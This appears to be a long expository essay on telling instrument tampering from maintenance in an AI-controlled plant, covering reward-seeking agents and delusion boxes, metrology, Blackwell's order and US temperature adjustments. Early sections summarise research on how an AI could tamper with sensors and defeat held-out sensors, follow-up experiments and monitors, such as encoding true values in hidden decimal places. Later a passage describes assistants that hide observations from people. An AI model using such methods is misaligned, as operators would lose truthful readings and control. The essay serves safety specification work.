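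Ring and Orseau considered four idealised agents. They argue that an agent that maximises reward will use the box to show the maximum reward, one that tries to reach a goal defined by its observations will use it to display the goal as achieved, and one that tries to predict its observations will use it to produce a sequence that is easy to predict. The fourth agent seeks knowledge, which means ruling out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible. It will not use the box consistently, because it cannot learn about the world outside from observations it has written itself. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) points out that these arguments, though written formally, are not complete proofs, and Ring and Orseau themselves label them "arguments".

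A specification over readings gives a controller the same opening that the first three agents had. However, the box does not define tampering, because calling its output a delusion assumes that its input was right. In world 1, the observation is already wrong when it reaches the box, so leaving the setting unchanged preserves the error and running the program "subtract 0.6" removes it.

### Extra sensors and later experiments

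Operators could try to detect tampering by using sensors the system does not expect, or by investigating afterwards. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes how several such plans could fail. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting an AI model to report the information it has about a situation, including what the sensors do not show.

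One plan is to hold out some sensors. The operators train the model to predict one set of sensors and withhold a second set, which they use to judge whether its answers are right. But the model might learn to predict both sets and give the answer that a person would infer from them. It might detect the hidden sensors or infer their positions from what the operators did in the past. Sensors that the operators install after training, and keep out of all the training data, would be harder to anticipate, but a model that can predict where people are likely to put sensors could account for them without detecting them.

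Another plan is to predict what a hypothetical sensor, such as a gauge on the far side of the vessel, would have shown. The operators can train the predictor only on sensors they installed, so its predictions for absent ones may be meaningless. Even a correct prediction might not help, because if the system tampers with every sensor it finds, it would have tampered with this gauge too, and the correct prediction would be the false reading.

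The third plan is to run an experiment afterwards, perhaps one that a second AI designs to expose a fault. This fails if the first system also controls the instruments that record the result, or the machinery that carries out the experiment. The Alignment Research Center argues that the system could tamper with these without blinding itself, by leaving the information in a form that only it can use. For example, a gauge that shows a false 9.700 bar could encode the true pressure in further decimal places.

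If the second AI is asked to show that a gauge is faulty, it may propose an experiment that itself breaks the gauge. If it can do this to any gauge, a suspicious result is not evidence of earlier tampering. Allowing only experiments that people fully understand would reduce this risk, but might leave none that can expose tampering.

An alternative test, which counts the steps needed to produce a suspicious result, can fail when tampering is extensive. It assumes that revealing existing tampering takes fewer steps than creating a suspicious result from nothing. In the Alignment Research Center's counterexample, a system spends 10*N* + 100 steps tampering so that undoing the work takes *N* steps. Revealing the tampering therefore takes 10 steps after 200 steps of tampering, but 210 after 2,200. If producing a suspicious result in an untouched plant takes 200 steps, and the existing tampering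 also hides any new interference, the heavily tampered plant looks cleaner than the untouched one.

Comparing the commands with those of known tampering has a similar weakness. Hidden tampering may begin with the same steps as tampering that people would notice, so a monitor could look for the resemblance. But a system could first install a device that cuts the system's power if it departs from a long sequence of actions chosen in advance. Any variation on the sequence would then lead to no tampering, so the monitor would have no noticeable version to compare with the hidden one.

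The Alignment Research Center says these failures are possible but does not estimate how likely they are. They matter most for systems whose abilities nobody can list. A pressure controller with a dozen commands cannot build secret machinery, and a verifier can check every sequence of those commands within the world model. But the case of the five creeping gauges requires only the ordinary adjustment command. Some researchers look for the difference between maintenance and tampering inside the AI that predicts the readings, which requires more than the readings.

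### Where redundancy works

Redundant gauges work well when their errors are independent. The best evidence comes from nuclear power plants, where several sensors, called transmitters, often measure the same pressure and send their measurements to the control room. The American company Analysis and Measurement Services (AMS) proposed comparing each transmitter with the average of its group, so that plants would no longer have to recalibrate them all on a fixed schedule.

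*Draft Safety Evaluation by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* reviews the record at Sizewell B, a British plant that ran this monitoring alongside manual calibration. The two methods agreed for 81.8% of calibrations. In 17.7%, monitoring flagged a transmitter that needed no adjustment, which adds labour but does not reduce safety. Monitoring missed only about 0.5% of the transmitters that manual calibration found to be bad. Several large studies also found that drift was random, with no common direction, as it must be for an average to be informative.

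NRC still asked what would happen if a whole group of transmitters drifted together, since comparing their readings would not reveal the drift. It wanted AMS to justify running transmitters for long periods without calibrating at least one per group against a known standard. In its *Response to Request for Additional Information* (2021), AMS cited studies that had found no problem with common drift, and put the failure rate of monitoring at about 1%, against about 5% for traditional calibration. It also added a "backstop", a maximum interval within which the plant must calibrate at least one transmitter in each group. NRC accepted the revised method on the basis of a safety evaluation dated August 2021.

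In this scheme, unlike in the case of the creeping gauges, a transmitter's distance from the average only flags it for a check. Technicians then check it by the traditional calibration procedure, so no transmitter is ever adjusted to match the others. The backstop would also expose the creep after the fact. If technicians compared any of the five gauges with a known pressure, and the controller could not influence the comparison, that gauge would read 0.5 or 0.6 bar too low.

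## Is tampering whatever makes a measurement less informative?

The world model contains the pressure as well as the reading, so a verifier can compute the gauge's channel, which is the probability of each reading at each pressure, before and after a command. No monitor in the plant can make this comparison. The comparison suggests defining an action on an instrument as tampering if it makes the instrument less informative about the state, and as maintenance if it does not. This definition doesn't depend on anyone's intent, but it requires an exact meaning for "less informative", which statisticians worked out in the early 1950s.

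### Blackwell's order

Suppose an alarm only has to distinguish a safe vessel from an unsafe one. When clean, it sounds with probability 0.95 if the vessel is unsafe and 0.05 if it is safe. When fouled, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. Someone with the clean alarm could imitate the fouled one, without knowing whether the vessel is safe, by rolling a die each time and reversing the signal on a six. In an unsafe vessel, this gives 0.95 × 5/6 + 0.05 × 1/6 = 0.8, and in a safe one, 0.05 × 5/6 + 0.95 × 1/6 = 0.2.

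Nobody can do the reverse and imitate the clean alarm with the fouled one, because they would have to report "alarm" with probability 1.25 when the fouled alarm sounds and −0.25 when it is silent.

One channel is *at least as informative* as another if someone can produce the second from the first by adding noise, using the same random procedure in every state. Statisticians call the second channel a *garbling* of the first, and they call this ranking Blackwell's order. Cleaning the alarm moves it up the order, while disconnecting it moves it to the bottom, because anyone can imitate a silent alarm by ignoring a working one. An alarm that always sounds is also at the bottom.

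The order also ranks channels by their usefulness. A person with the better channel can always add the noise and then decide as before, so the better channel never does worse (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017, *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*). The converse is harder to prove. If one channel does at least as well as another in every decision, whatever the stakes and the odds, then the second is a garbling of the first. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, proved this for two states and left the general case open. Sherman and Stein then proved it for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, removed that restriction.

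Suppose the vessel is unsafe one day in ten. Shutting down for the day means a loss of 1 unit, whether or not it was necessary, and running an unsafe vessel means a loss of 20. An operator who makes the best use of the clean alarm loses 0.24 units a day on average. The average loss rises to 0.66 with the fouled alarm. It rises to 1 with a disconnected alarm, because the operator's best choice is then to shut down every day.

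The order is also convenient for a specification. When there are finitely many states and readings, a verifier can use linear programming to look for a suitable garbling. Blackwell also showed in 1951 that improving one of several independent experiments never makes the combination less informative, so cleaning one alarm in a group whose errors are independent cannot make the group less informative.

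### Interference by a helpful assistant

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) used this order in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* to define interference with what a person sees. In their games, a human and an AI assistant have the same goals, but only the human knows them, and each may see only part of the world. An action by the assistant is *observation-interfering* if another available action would have had the same effect on the state and the same immediate reward but given the human a strictly more informative observation, whatever the human did at that moment. Because the alternative must have the same effect and reward, the definition doesn't count actions that block the view for the sake of something else, such as closing a valve in an emergency when this also cuts off a gauge.

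Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant must sometimes interfere even when it shares the human's goals. In their example, a human asks a computer for the available versions of CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its graphics processors. There are ten versions, some of them unavailable and some incompatible with the other software on the machine. The assistant knows which are compatible, the human does not, and the assistant can only choose which versions to hide from the list. All but one of its 1,024 possible actions interfere, the exception being to hide nothing. The best policy is to hide the incompatible versions, so that a human who takes the list at face value installs one that works.

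The assistant has to interfere here because it has no other way to convey something it knows. If everything the assistant observes can be worked out from the human's observations, some optimal pair of policies involves no interfering actions. The same is true if the assistant can send the human unlimited messages. Emmons and colleagues caution that people need time to read real messages and may misunderstand them.

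The incentive also disappears if we compare whole policies instead of single actions. A human who knows that the assistant hides exactly the incompatible versions can learn from the shortened list which versions will work, which she could not learn from the full list. Hiding them is therefore not interference at the level of policies. Emmons and colleagues prove that every such game has an optimal pair of policies without interference at this level. Roughly, if a more informative policy with the same other effects is available, the assistant can adopt it and the human can add the old policy's noise herself.

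This result implies that a policy as a whole may not count as interference even when each act of blanking or overwriting a reading does. Suppose a controller knows the true pressure from a private sensor and blanks a fouled gauge whenever the pressure is above 10.0 bar. An operator who knows the policy can tell from the blank screen that the pressure is above 10.0 bar, but one who doesn't will see only a broken gauge. Emmons and colleagues give a similar example, in which an assistant overwrites a crude temperature signal with its own estimate. The verifier can examine the controller's policy, but the operators in the control room may know nothing about it.

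### Human limitations

The argument that the human can add the noise herself assumes that she responds optimally. Emmons and colleagues show that interference can help when she does not. In one example, a human choosing between two computers cares much more about whether a machine specialises in graphics than about the make of its processor. If neither machine specialises in graphics, her choice reveals only the minor preference. The assistant can make one of them look like a graphics machine, learn the major preference from her choice, and use it in a later decision worth ten times as much. She could have signalled that preference by choosing according to a prearranged code, but Emmons and colleagues consider this implausible. The trick is also unnecessary if she can tell the assistant what she prefers.

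In another example, the human makes random errors, more often when the options are close in value. This is the *Boltzmann* model of choice, in which the probability of an option grows exponentially with its expected value. She must pick one of two settings for a command. The wrong one is worth 0, and the right one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A full manual page shows which setting is right and what it is worth, while a short summary shows only which is right. She often errs when the manual shows that the values are 1 and 0, whereas with the summary she always chooses between an expected 4 and 0. At a moderate level of rationality, she gets 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, so the less informative page is slightly better.

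Emmons and colleagues also simulated a game with five products. Each product has two qualities, both random numbers between 0 and 1, and is worth their sum. The human sees the first quality of every product. The assistant sees the second quality of some of them and can block products so the human can't choose them. They varied the human's rationality and the assistant's knowledge, and ran 30,000 trials to estimate the average payoff in each setting.

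When the assistant knew two of the second qualities and the human chose almost at random, the assistant did best by blocking four products, which made the choice for her. Blocking became less useful as she became more rational, because it wasted what she knew. The limiting cases can be calculated directly. A human who chooses at random gets 1.00 on average with nothing blocked and 1.21 with four products blocked. A perfectly rational one gets 1.33 with nothing blocked, 1.35 with one blocked and 1.21 with four. A ban on interference would therefore lower the payoff very little for a careful human in this game, and much more for a careless one. Blocking was more worthwhile the more of the second qualities the assistant knew, and when it knew none, every additional block lowered the payoff.

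### Applying the definition to a plant

The definition of an interfering action works better for a single observation than for a lasting change to an instrument. The state includes the alarm's condition, so disconnecting the alarm changes the state in a way that no action leaving it connected can. Read literally, the definition therefore does not count disconnection as interference.

One could divide the state into a process part, such as pressure and temperature, and an instrument part, such as dirt, offsets and wiring. The alternative action would then have to match only the effect on the process. Disconnecting the alarm would count as interference, because the controller could have left it connected with the same effect on the vessel.

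Cleaning would also count as tampering under this definition. If the controller takes the alarm out of service for an hour to clean it, the alarm is silent in every state during that hour, so a fouled alarm would have been more informative. Over a whole month, the order does not rank the two alarms, because neither one's signals are a garbling of the other's. The cleaned alarm is better for the rest of the month, but if the pressure rises and falls again within the hour, its later signals may not show it, while the fouled alarm might have sounded. A specification based on this order therefore needs a separate rule for outages.

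The requirement of equal immediate reward also causes problems. A disconnected alarm uses no electricity, so if the reward includes the electricity bill, disconnecting the alarm gives a slightly different reward from leaving it connected and no longer counts as interference. Allowing a small difference in reward would close this loophole, but someone has to choose how small. The same problem affects neglect. Leaving the alarm dirty counts as interference if cleaning is free and needs no outage, but not if cleaning lowers the immediate reward at all.

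Emmons and colleagues acknowledge some smaller faults in their definition. It doesn't account for what the human already knows, so hiding a computer's unchanging Linux version from someone who has just seen it can count as interference. It also compares an action only with other single actions, so it may miss interference that shows up only in comparison with a random mixture of them.

### Informative but misleading

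Suppose someone swaps the clean alarm's wires so that it sounds with probability 0.05 when the vessel is unsafe and 0.95 when it is safe. This loses no information, since an operator who knows about the swap can treat silence as the alarm. Rauh and colleagues therefore regard channels that differ only in their output labels as equivalent. But an operator who still shuts down when the alarm sounds will be wrong 19 times in 20. At the costs given earlier, this operator loses 2.76 units a day, compared with 1 unit for an operator with no alarm.

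A fixed offset is the same kind of change. Anyone who knows that the gauge reads 0.6 bar too low can add 0.6 to the reading. In the original pair of worlds, the command to subtract 0.6 corrects a fouled gauge in one world and falsifies a sound gauge in the other. It doesn't change how informative either gauge is, so Blackwell's order gives no reason to permit the command in one world and forbid it in the other.

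The order assumes that the operator knows the instrument's channel. One could instead average over the channels the operator thinks possible. If the operator considers swapped and unswapped wires equally likely, then as far as the operator can tell, the alarm sounds with probability 0.5 in both states and is worthless. A secret swap would then count as a loss of information. However, the specification would have to describe the operator's beliefs, and it is simpler to describe the rule the operator uses to read the instrument.

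Prostate cancer screening is a real case of a fixed rule applied to different channels. Doctors measure prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein in the blood. *Interassay Variability and Clinical Implications of Five Different Prostate-specific Antigen Assays* traces the common threshold of 4 micrograms per litre to a 1986 study by the first manufacturer of the test. Other manufacturers recommend other thresholds, but doctors often ignore them. According to *Age-specific percentile-based prostate-specific antigen cutoff values predict the risk of prostate cancer*, the Beckman and Siemens tests read about 20% and 16% lower than the Roche test. A sample that reads 4.5 on the Roche test would read about 3.6 or 3.8 on the others, below the threshold. The lower readings are not less informative, because a doctor who knew which test the laboratory had used could correct for the difference. But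 doctors who don't adjust the threshold can miss cancers.

More information can do harm even when the labels are right. Whitmeyer (2023), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, considers a person who starts with a 50% belief that a bet will win. The bet wins 20 or loses 30, so it is worth taking only if the chance of winning is above 60%. Evidence from one source should move the person's belief to 0 or 75%, and evidence from a strictly more informative source should move it to 0, 62.5% or 87.5%. Suppose the person always moves half as far from 50% as the evidence warrants. With the first source, the person believes 62.5% when the belief should be 75%, and correctly takes the bet. With the second, the person believes 56.25% when the belief should be 62.5%, and wrongly declines. The average winnings are 5 with the first source and about 4.6 with the second. Whitmeyer proves that, among rules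 that distort correct beliefs in a way that does not depend on the signal, only Bayes' rule guarantees that more information never hurts and that strictly more information helps in some decision.

### Accuracy under a fixed reading rule

A definition of tampering therefore needs a second condition. In every state, the action must not lower the probability that the overseer's existing reading rule gives a correct claim. For the gauge, a correct claim is one within 0.1 bar of the pressure, and for the alarm it is the right verdict. Swapping the wires fails this condition because it lowers the probability of a right verdict from 0.95 to 0.05. Subtracting 0.6 bar passes in world 1, where it makes a wrong reading right, and fails in world 2, where it makes a right one wrong. The condition separates the two worlds, which Blackwell's order could not do.

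The condition must hold in every state, because a condition on average accuracy would reward the controller for cutting the alarm's wire. A disconnected alarm never sounds, so it is right whenever the vessel is safe. If the vessel is safe nine days in ten, the disconnected alarm is right 90% of the time, while the fouled one is right only 80% of the time.

For an alarm with two signals, the second condition makes the first unnecessary. If the alarm is better than chance, any change that makes it no less likely to sound in the unsafe state and no more likely to sound in the safe one leaves it at least as informative as before. For instruments with more readings, both conditions are needed. Suppose a controller makes the gauge show 9.0 at every pressure up to 10.0 bar and 11.0 at every pressure above it. Accuracy is perfect if the specification checks only verdicts, but the operators can no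 longer see the pressure rising towards the limit, which is a loss of information under Blackwell's order.

Researchers in other fields also distinguish the two properties. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) compares people's probability judgments from two phases of an experiment. To test whether the later judgments were more informative, the researchers first recalibrated both sets so that general overconfidence or excess caution would not affect the comparison. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) classifies tampering with an AI agent's harness, the software in which the agent runs. One category covers measurements that no longer support the stated conclusion about their target, and another covers records that do not match the event or value they represent. An auditor must be able to categorize a case by comparing what is observable before and after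 the change, without considering the model's intent or whether the change benefited it. This works when the auditor can inspect the harness and its records directly, but nobody can inspect the pressure in a vessel that way.

### Replacements that the order cannot rank

Cleaning and disconnecting are easy cases because one alarm is a garbling of the other. A replacement may be better in one respect and worse in another. Suppose the clean alarm breaks, and the only spare is a different model that sounds with probability 0.7 when the vessel is unsafe and never when it is safe. The spare misses more overpressures than the clean alarm did but gives fewer false alarms.

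Blackwell's 1951 paper has a quick test for comparing two-signal experiments. Starting from even odds, the clean alarm moves the probability that the vessel is unsafe to 5% or 95%, depending on the signal. The fouled alarm moves it to 20% or 80%, and the spare to about 23% or 100%. One alarm is at least as informative as another exactly when the range between its two probabilities contains the other's. The clean alarm's range contains the fouled alarm's, but the spare's range neither contains nor fits inside either of them.

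Error rates lead to the same conclusion. Goela and Raginsky (2018), in *Channel Polarization through the Lens of Blackwell Measures*, describe each channel by the set of error-rate combinations that reading rules can achieve with it. One channel dominates another if its set contains the other's. A plant that tolerates no false alarms can catch 70% of overpressures with the spare and none with the clean alarm. If it tolerates false alarms 5% of the time, it can catch 95% with the clean alarm and 71.5% with the spare.

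So which alarm is better depends on the stakes. The table gives the average daily loss when the vessel is unsafe one day in ten, running an unsafe vessel causes a loss of 20, and the operator makes the best use of the alarm.

| Alarm | Sounds if unsafe | Sounds if safe | Loss if a shutdown costs 1 | Loss if a shutdown costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 1.5 |
| Fouled | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.66 | 2.0 |
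| Spare | 0.7 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.3 |
| Disconnected | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

When shutdowns are cheap, the spare is much worse than the clean alarm and slightly worse than the fouled one, but it is the best of the four when shutdowns are expensive.

Measuring information in bits would rank any two alarms, but the alarm that provides more bits is not always more useful. If the vessel is unsafe one day in ten, the clean alarm provides about 0.30 bits about the vessel's state and the spare provides about 0.28, yet the spare is better when a shutdown costs 10. Rauh and colleagues note that a channel can even provide at least as many bits as another whatever the odds of each state, and still not be above it in Blackwell's order.

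*Weighted Garbling* (2024) proposes a more permissive order because Blackwell's leaves so many experiments incomparable. With two states, the new order ranks channels by the most extreme beliefs they can produce. For two-signal alarms, this compares the same ranges as before, so the spare remains unranked.

A specification could also measure how far one channel falls short of another. *Transitional Conditional Independence* (2021) describes one such measure, the statistician Lucien Le Cam's *deficiency*, which is the error that remains when one channel is garbled to match the other as closely as possible. Adding noise to the clean alarm can match the spare to within 0.035 in both states, but adding noise to the spare can match the clean alarm only to within about 0.18. If the specification permitted replacements with a deficiency of at most 0.05, the plant could replace the spare with the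 clean alarm but not the reverse. The verifier should compare each replacement with the original instrument, not the previous one, because small losses could otherwise add up, as the eighteen small adjustments did.

The accuracy condition is even stricter. It forbids replacing the clean alarm with the spare, because that makes a correct verdict less likely when the vessel is unsafe, and it forbids switching back, because that makes a correct verdict less likely when the vessel is safe. If operators want to use such spares, they have to state in the plant's specification how bad misses and false alarms are.

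### Informative about what?

Both conditions refer to a variable in the world model, and whether an action meets them can depend on which variable is chosen. Closing the valve between the vessel and the gauge makes the gauge nearly useless for measuring the pressure in the vessel, but loses no information about the pressure at the gauge's port. The engineer who writes the specification has to pick the right variable, and the definition of informativeness doesn't help with that choice.

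The choice of variable also matters when several seem suitable. Rauh and colleagues construct a system with three states and merge two of them into one class. Two instruments have identical channels from the classes to their readings, so exchanging them changes nothing if the specification names the class. But for one decision that depends on the original state, the average payoff is 0.5 with the first instrument and 0.375 with the second. If the specification names the original state, replacing the first instrument with the second therefore fails the informativeness condition.

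The question of whether naming the pressure makes truth formal or only assumes it concerns the whole world model. To find a real gauge's channel, an engineer has to apply known pressures.

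## How does measurement science tell a correction from a falsification?

In metrology, the science of measurement, applying known pressures to a gauge is routine. To find out whether a change corrected an instrument or spoiled it, a metrologist compares the instrument with an accepted standard before and after the change. The result does not depend on the motive for the change.

### Calibration, adjustment, verification and traceability

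Metrologists take their terms from OIML's *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (2012), which a committee of eight international organisations, the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), maintains. Four of them matter for the gauge:

- *Calibration* has two steps, both under specified conditions. The first establishes how an instrument's readings relate to the values that measurement standards provide, with uncertainties on both sides. The second uses that relation to get from a reading to a measurement result. Nothing in JCGM's definition involves changing the instrument.
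- *Adjustment* does change the instrument, so that it gives prescribed readings for given values of the quantity. JCGM's entry *adjustment of a measuring system* warns against confusing this with calibration. Calibration has to come first, and the instrument usually needs calibrating again afterwards.
- *Verification*, in JCGM's entry *verification*, means providing objective evidence that an item meets specified requirements, such as a manufacturer's tolerance. It is unrelated to the verifier that checks proofs.
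- *Metrological traceability* is a property of a measurement result. According to JCGM's entry *metrological traceability*, a result has it if a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations connects the result to a reference. Each calibration in the chain adds to the uncertainty.

Calibration alone would be enough for world 1. Once the operators know that the gauge reads 0.6 bar too high, they can subtract 0.6 on paper and leave the gauge as it is, which changes the reading rule instead of the channel. Adjustment is more practical if an alarm is wired to the gauge, because the alarm will keep sounding at the wrong pressure whatever the operators have written down.

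The definition of adjustment is also easier to formalise than the IEC's intent-based definition of maintenance. It requires prescribed readings, which the pressure gauge's reading rule already provides by stating that the gauge should show 10.0 at 10.0 bar. In world 2, the command to subtract 0.6 makes the gauge show 9.4 at that pressure, so it is not an adjustment, whatever the intent behind the command.

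### Testing the gauge at known pressures

One common pressure standard is a piston with weights on it. A piston with an area of 1 square centimetre and a load of about 10.2 kilograms balances a pressure 10 bar above that of the surrounding air. Suppose the plant has such a device, whose pressures are known to within 0.02 bar. When the alarm sounds at 10.3 bar, the operators treat it as genuine for the time being. A technician closes the valve to the vessel, connects the gauge to the piston and takes readings at 8, 10 and 12 bar. The controller then subtracts 0.6 bar from the gauge's output, and the technician repeats the test.

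| Pressure applied | World 1, before | World 1, after | World 2, before | World 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.0 bar | 8.6 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 7.4 |
| 10.0 bar | 10.6 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.4 |
| 12.0 bar | 12.6 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 11.4 |

The safety proof requires the gauge to read within 0.1 bar of the true pressure. Because the piston may be off by 0.02 bar, the technician accepts the gauge only if it reads within 0.08 bar of the piston's stated value. In world 1, the gauge fails this test before the command and passes it afterward, so the command was a correction. In world 2 the results are reversed, so the command was a falsification.

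The second test would be enough to reject the command in world 2, but the first establishes what the earlier readings meant. If the gauge was sound, the reading of 10.3 was right and the vessel was over its limit. If a gauge turns out to have been reading 0.6 too low, the vessel may have been over its limit for weeks, and adjusting the gauge without testing it first would destroy the evidence. Technicians call the first test "as found". *Calibration vs. Adjustment*, by patrickjester, uses the term for a calibration done before anyone touches the instrument.

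The technician needs to test the gauge at several pressures because a needle stuck at 10 would pass a test at 10 bar. A gauge that is accurate on a cool, steady bench may be inaccurate next to a hot compressor, which is one reason the definition of calibration refers to specified conditions.

### Why metrologists moved from true values to stated uncertainty

The pressures in this test are "known" only in a limited sense. JCGM's entry *true quantity value* describes true values as unknowable in practice because the model behind a measurement may be incorrect or somebody may have made a mistake in carrying it out.

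Metrologists nevertheless used to describe their aim as getting as close as possible to a single true value. In this *Error Approach*, according to OIML's edition of the vocabulary, the distance from the true value consisted of random and systematic errors. The two kinds needed different treatment, and no rule existed for combining them. Metrologists could usually estimate only an upper limit on the total error. In 1980, the International Committee for Weights and Measures recommended treating all components of uncertainty alike, as variances that add by the ordinary rules of probability, whether they came from statistics or from other knowledge.

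This led to the *Uncertainty Approach*, in which a measurement yields an interval of reasonable values for a quantity, assuming nobody made a mistake. More information can narrow the interval but never reduce it to a point, because no definition of a quantity is complete. For example, a specification might refer to "the pressure in the vessel" without naming a height. If the vessel holds a metre of water, the pressure at the bottom is about 0.1 bar higher than at the surface, a difference as large as the gauge's whole tolerance.

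A third version, which the vocabulary attributes to the IEC, is the most useful for a safety specification. It defines the interval as the values of the measurement standards that would have given the same reading. In world 1, a reading of 10.3 means about 9.7 bar because a standard pressure of 9.7 bar would have produced it. In world 2, the same reading means about 10.3 bar. This version refers only to readings and standards, but it assumes that the gauge responds to the vessel as it does to the standard.

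The 2012 edition is neutral between these approaches and keeps the term "true value" because it is common and important. The draft of the fourth edition, ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), defines error and accuracy by comparison with reference values and treats true values as a special case. Luca Mari, who represents the IEC on the committee but was giving a personal view, argued in *Fundamental concepts of metrology* (2025) that a "public and transparent statement of reliability", not truth, distinguishes a measurement from an opinion.

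The committee has not settled on a definition of uncertainty. One proposal for the new edition was "doubt about the value of the measurand that remains after making a measurement" (the measurand is the quantity one wants to measure). JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026) records that about 450 people gave their opinion of this proposal at a webinar in July 2025. Two thirds were in favour, but half also wanted more justification. The two working groups involved could not agree, and the draft that went to a vote in 2026 kept the old mathematical definition. This is convenient for a formal specification, because a verifier can compute only with a mathematically defined quantity, such as a standard deviation.

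Stated uncertainties also let us calculate the total uncertainty from the chain of calibrations behind the piston. Suppose a national institute's pressure standard has an uncertainty of 0.0005 bar, as a standard deviation. A commercial laboratory that calibrates against it adds 0.003 bar, and the plant's piston, which the laboratory calibrates, adds 0.01 bar. If the three are independent, the total is √(0.0005² + 0.003² + 0.01²), or about 0.0105 bar. Doubling this to cover about 95% of cases gives the 0.02 bar in the example. Nearly all of it comes from the piston's own 0.01 bar, so a better national standard would hardly improve the plant's test.

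The five creeping gauges lacked such a chain, since each was compared only with the other four. JCGM notes, however, that traceability does not guarantee that the uncertainty is small enough for a given purpose or that nobody has made a mistake.

### Running the old and new instruments together

A technician can calibrate a replacement gauge on the piston, but the operators also want to know whether a step in the readings on the day of the exchange came from the process or from the instrument. The usual solution is to connect both gauges to the vessel for a while and compare them. If each has independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05 bar, a single difference between them has a standard deviation of about 0.07 bar, and the average of 50 differences has a standard deviation of about 0.01 bar. Fifty paired readings are therefore enough to find an offset much smaller than the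 0.1 bar tolerance.

An advantage of an overlap over a bench test is that both gauges run in the real heat and vibration of the plant. But it covers only the pressures that occur while both are running. If the vessel stays at 9.7 bar throughout, the comparison does not show how the new gauge behaves at 10.3 bar, nor does it show which gauge is right. Matching the new gauge to a fouled one would copy the 0.6 bar error to the new one, so at least one of the two must be checked against a standard.

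### The adjustments to the US temperature record

An overlap between instruments is impossible once the old one is gone. Climate scientists face this problem with the US Historical Climatology Network, which has 1,218 weather stations and records going back to 1895. Most of the stations have moved, changed instruments or changed their routine at least three times in the past century. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) adjusts their readings to remove the effects of these changes. Because the adjustments roughly double the US warming trend over the same period, critics have accused the agency of tampering with the data.

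Two changes account for most of the effect. Since 1950, many observers have switched from afternoon to morning thermometer readings. These thermometers record the highest and lowest temperature since the last reset. If an observer resets one on a hot afternoon and the next day is cooler, the temperature just after the reset becomes the next day's maximum, so that heat counts twice. Morning readings count cold nights twice in the same way. Skeptical Science's *Understanding Time of Observation Bias* estimates that a switch from afternoon to morning lowers recorded temperatures by about 0.6 °C. Averaged over the country, the drop was about 0.25 °C. Between 1980 and 2000, many stations also replaced liquid-in-glass thermometers with electronic sensors, which gave maximum temperatures about 0.5 °C lower and minimum temperatures about 0.35 °C higher.

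NOAA first corrects for the time of observation, then handles everything else with an algorithm that compares each station with its neighbours. If one station suddenly becomes half a degree cooler than nearly all the stations around it and stays that way, the algorithm treats the step as a change at the station rather than in the climate, and removes it. *Assessing U.S. temperature adjustments using the Climate Reference Network* (2016) reports that such adjustments have a relatively small effect on the global record. The effect is larger in the United States because its volunteer-run stations have changed so often.

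To tell whether the adjustments are corrections, one has to compare the readings with a standard before and after adjustment, as with the pressure gauge. The size and direction of the adjustments are not enough. NOAA began building a suitable standard, the Climate Reference Network, in 2001, partly in response to criticism. Its stations stand on open land away from towns, and each has three temperature sensors calibrated to the standards of the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

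Hausfather, Cowtan and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating the impact of U.S. Historical Climatology Network homogenization*, used this network to test the adjustments for January 2004 to August 2015. NOAA's algorithm normally includes the reference stations among the neighbours, so they reran it without those stations to keep the test independent. They then paired old stations with reference stations up to 100 miles away, which gave 651 pairs, and calculated the trend in the difference between the two records in each pair. If the old station had no faults, this trend should be close to zero, apart from real differences between the two places.

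The adjustments brought the trends much closer to those of the reference stations, especially where the raw trends had been furthest off. They also reduced the variation between the old stations to about the level found among the reference stations. Monthly temperatures also moved closer to the reference, with statistically significant improvements for maximum, minimum and average temperatures. If NOAA had been falsifying individual stations' records, the adjustments should have moved them away from the reference.

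For the national average, however, the comparison did not distinguish raw from adjusted data. In remarks quoted by Skeptical Science, Hausfather explained that the faults of individual stations roughly cancelled out in those years. The large adjustments, which double the century's trend, apply to earlier decades, when there was no reference network. Hausfather and colleagues consider their result only suggestive for that period, because the kinds of fault may have changed.

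*An Intercomparison of Temperature Trends in the U.S. Historical Climatology Network* (Vose, Applequist and colleagues, 2012) provides evidence for some of the earlier years. It compares the station record from 1979 to 2008, a period that includes the change of thermometers, with six reanalyses, which reconstruct past weather by combining a physical model with observations. The adjusted station data showed warming of 0.327 °C per decade, and the reanalyses showed 0.342 °C on average. The trend in the raw station data was significantly lower.

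The adjustments left one discrepancy in the 2016 study largely uncorrected. Maximum temperatures rose more slowly at the old stations than at the reference stations. This difference appeared across most of the pairs, so Hausfather and colleagues suspect the instruments. The reference stations blow air over their sensors with a fan, and most of the old ones do not. An algorithm that looks for stations out of line with their neighbours cannot find a fault that the neighbours share, so nobody could have noticed this one without the separate network. The remaining error makes the adjusted record show too little warming, whereas the accusation was that the adjustments exaggerated it.

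The evidence is good but not wholly independent of NOAA, the agency accused of tampering. NOAA runs both networks, and two of the study's four authors worked there and had developed the algorithm under test. But the researchers published their code, and groups outside NOAA have obtained similar results with different adjustment methods. A critic who still suspects tampering would have to claim that the reference stations happen to have matching errors.

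### The experimenters' regress

The sociologist Harry Collins argued in 1985 that experiment alone can never refute such a critic. Scientists regard a result as correct if a good instrument produced it, and they regard an instrument as good if it gives correct results. Collins called this circle the *experimenters' regress*. He claimed that no formal criterion can show whether an instrument is working, and that scientists escape the circle by negotiating, influenced partly by their careers and other interests.

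Collins's main example was the search for gravitational waves in the early 1970s. The physicist Joseph Weber reported detecting them, but six other experiments found nothing. Whether Weber's detector or the other six were bad depended on whether the waves existed. There was no known gravitational wave to test the detectors with, so the critics gave theirs pulses of known energy instead. Collins replied that a substitute signal proves nothing unless one already knows that the detector responds to it as it would to a real wave.

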